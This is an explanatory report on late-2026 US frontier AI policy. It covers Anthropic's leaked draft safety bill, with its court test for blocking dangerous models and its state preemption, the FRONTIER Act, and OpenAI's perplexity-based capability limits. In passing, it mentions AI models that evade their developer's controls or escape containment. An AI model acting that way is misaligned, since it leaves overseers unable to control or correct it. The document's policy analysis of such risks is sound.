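On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it contained proposals it had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Next Web had covered those earlier proposals under the headline *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The draft includes that power but makes it hard to use.

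Under the Anthropic bill described in Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

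The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same figures, but it would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order and defend it in court afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model.

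If an evaluator found that the model in the earlier example, which can break into a well-defended corporate network, posed an imminent risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department would then have to build its own case and take it to the judge. Federal judges can act within a day in an emergency, so the delay need not be long. The bigger problem is proof, because the department would have to show that a disaster was both foreseeable and imminent, against the company that knew the model best. Judges give some weight to an agency's findings in most technical disputes, but the draft would remove that advantage.

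The judge would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. Judges weigh the harm on both sides in ordinary injunction cases, and this judge might do so anyway. But a law that lists only one side gives the developer's lawyers an easy argument, and Anthropic could fix this by adding one sentence.

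#### Evaluators and state laws

The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license, and they could certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, so a company could not offer a bonus for a favorable report but could hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Companies would also pay the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, but a lenient verifier could lose its federal license.

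Anthropic's draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports for frontier AI. That would affect the laws in California and New York and a newer one in Illinois, but not state laws on child safety or civil rights. These provisions are close to those of the FRONTIER Act, but the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from seeking a suspension.

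Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. He seems to be right about court orders, because a state can currently ask its own courts to forbid a threatened harm. But the draft would improve on existing law at an earlier stage by requiring evaluations and incident reports.

Hashim's most serious objection was that the Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With state laws preempted as well, only Congress could strengthen the rules. A statute that fixed the rules for that year's models could be badly out of date within two years. Letting the department update the rules would be a better trade for preemption.

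#### What the draft did better, and why Anthropic wrote it

Hashim also thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, with good rules on how companies should secure their models and provisions on models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. The draft would also protect whistleblowers, an issue on which ARI had criticized the House bill. These provisions address some of Coxon's fears more directly than most of the September bills. However, like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, the draft's power to block a model was meant for much larger disasters than the attack on Hugging Face. None of that summer's known incidents seems to have done anywhere near $1 billion in damage.

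After the June order and Trump's attack on Amodei, Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quoted, thought the company now feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone.

A court is a reasonable protection against a president who wants to punish a company. The FRONTIER Act offers some of that protection, but only after the order is issued. In a real emergency it is better to stop the model first and argue afterward, because the harm from a biological weapon, unlike a company's losses from a delayed release, can't be reversed.

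The criticism is also slight evidence against the theory that Anthropic's allies had organized the September alarm. Transformer, where Hashim wrote, has funding ties to the Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz. If Anthropic were directing these groups, they should have received its bill more favorably.

#### The promise to rewrite it

Within four days, Anthropic had told lawmakers that it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough". He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints, but made no firm promise about the court test or the evaluators. Preemption was probably the hardest part to defend, because Anthropic had supported state AI safety laws and said it wanted states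 to keep strengthening them.

It is not known whether any member of Congress planned to introduce the draft. The draft may have mattered more to the Senate talks among Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Politico report, those talks had met resistance from Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups, who wanted the government to do more of the reviewing. Their opponents could now point out that even the company best known for its concern about safety preferred private evaluators.

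### A limit that companies could measure

The companies also continued their September discussion about slowing down. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

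This was more definite than Altman's September comments on pacing, because OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested a possible measure, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives it 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5. Developers could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had met a condition, such as showing that they could reliably shut the model down.

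Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This training can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

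Kaplan's objection is strong, but it does not rule out limits. Perplexity has one advantage over the number of training operations, the measure used in several of the bills, because it falls when a better algorithm improves the model without more computing. A limit that combined perplexity with direct tests of hacking and biological skills would be harder to evade, though Congress would still have to decide who ran the tests. An agreement among companies would not bind a company that left it, and would face the antitrust problem Benton had raised.

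### The election and the next Congress

The winner of each chamber on November 3 is unconfirmed, so the plans for 2027 have to allow for either party being in control. Either way, neither party was likely to have 60 senators or enough votes to override a veto, so a federal safety law would still need support from both parties and, most likely, Trump's signature.

Signs from before the election suggest that voters cared more about electricity than about extinction. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted for his past support of data centers, and Husted led the Senate effort to pass the electricity bill. AI as a whole had ranked low among voters' concerns in September. Even a defeat for Husted would be weak evidence, since voters had many other reasons to choose between the two men. Comparing candidates who had supported data centers with others from the same party in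 similar districts would give better evidence.

The majority party in each chamber chairs its committees. If Democrats won the House, Frank Pallone would be in line to replace Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, as chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the FRONTIER Act before it. If they won the Senate, Cantwell would be likely to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, and the main Senate bill would probably give the government a larger role in reviewing models. If Republicans kept the Senate, Cruz or another Republican would remain in charge of that bill's text.

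The House can create a select committee by majority vote, so Lieu's proposal depends mainly on a Democratic victory and on Jeffries, who had not committed to it. Gallego's Senate plan needs no law, but it is harder to pass because senators can hold up a resolution by refusing to end debate. He might need 60 votes or an agreement between the party leaders.

Two recent House committees show how much the details of a new one would matter. After Democrats won the House in 2018, they created a select committee on climate change, but it could not issue subpoenas on its own or send bills to the floor. It published a long report in 2020, and Congress did not pass a major climate law until 2022. In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with China's Communist Party. Its Republican and Democratic leaders sponsored the bill to force the sale of TikTok, which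 became law in April 2024, about 15 months after the committee began. The second committee is the better model for AI, although 15 months is a long time to wait if Amodei's forecast is roughly correct.

### The lame-duck session

No committee or floor vote on any of the main frontier AI bills has been confirmed between November 9, when the House planned to return, and December 5.

Senators did question one industry leader, Jensen Huang of Nvidia. He told a Senate hearing on December 3 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Chip smuggling matters to the debate about slowing down because it would shrink the American lead even if no American company paused. But Congress cannot learn how to decide whether a model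 is safe from a hearing on chip exports.

By December 5 the sponsors had little time left. Government funding was due to run out on December 11, so Congress had to pass another spending bill or allow a shutdown. Congress could still add a short AI provision to that bill or the annual defense bill, but party leaders usually add only provisions that both sides have already accepted, and the Senate negotiators had not announced an agreement. After January 3 a sponsor could reintroduce any of the bills in a day, but they would have to collect cosponsors again and wait for a new committee chair to schedule a hearing.
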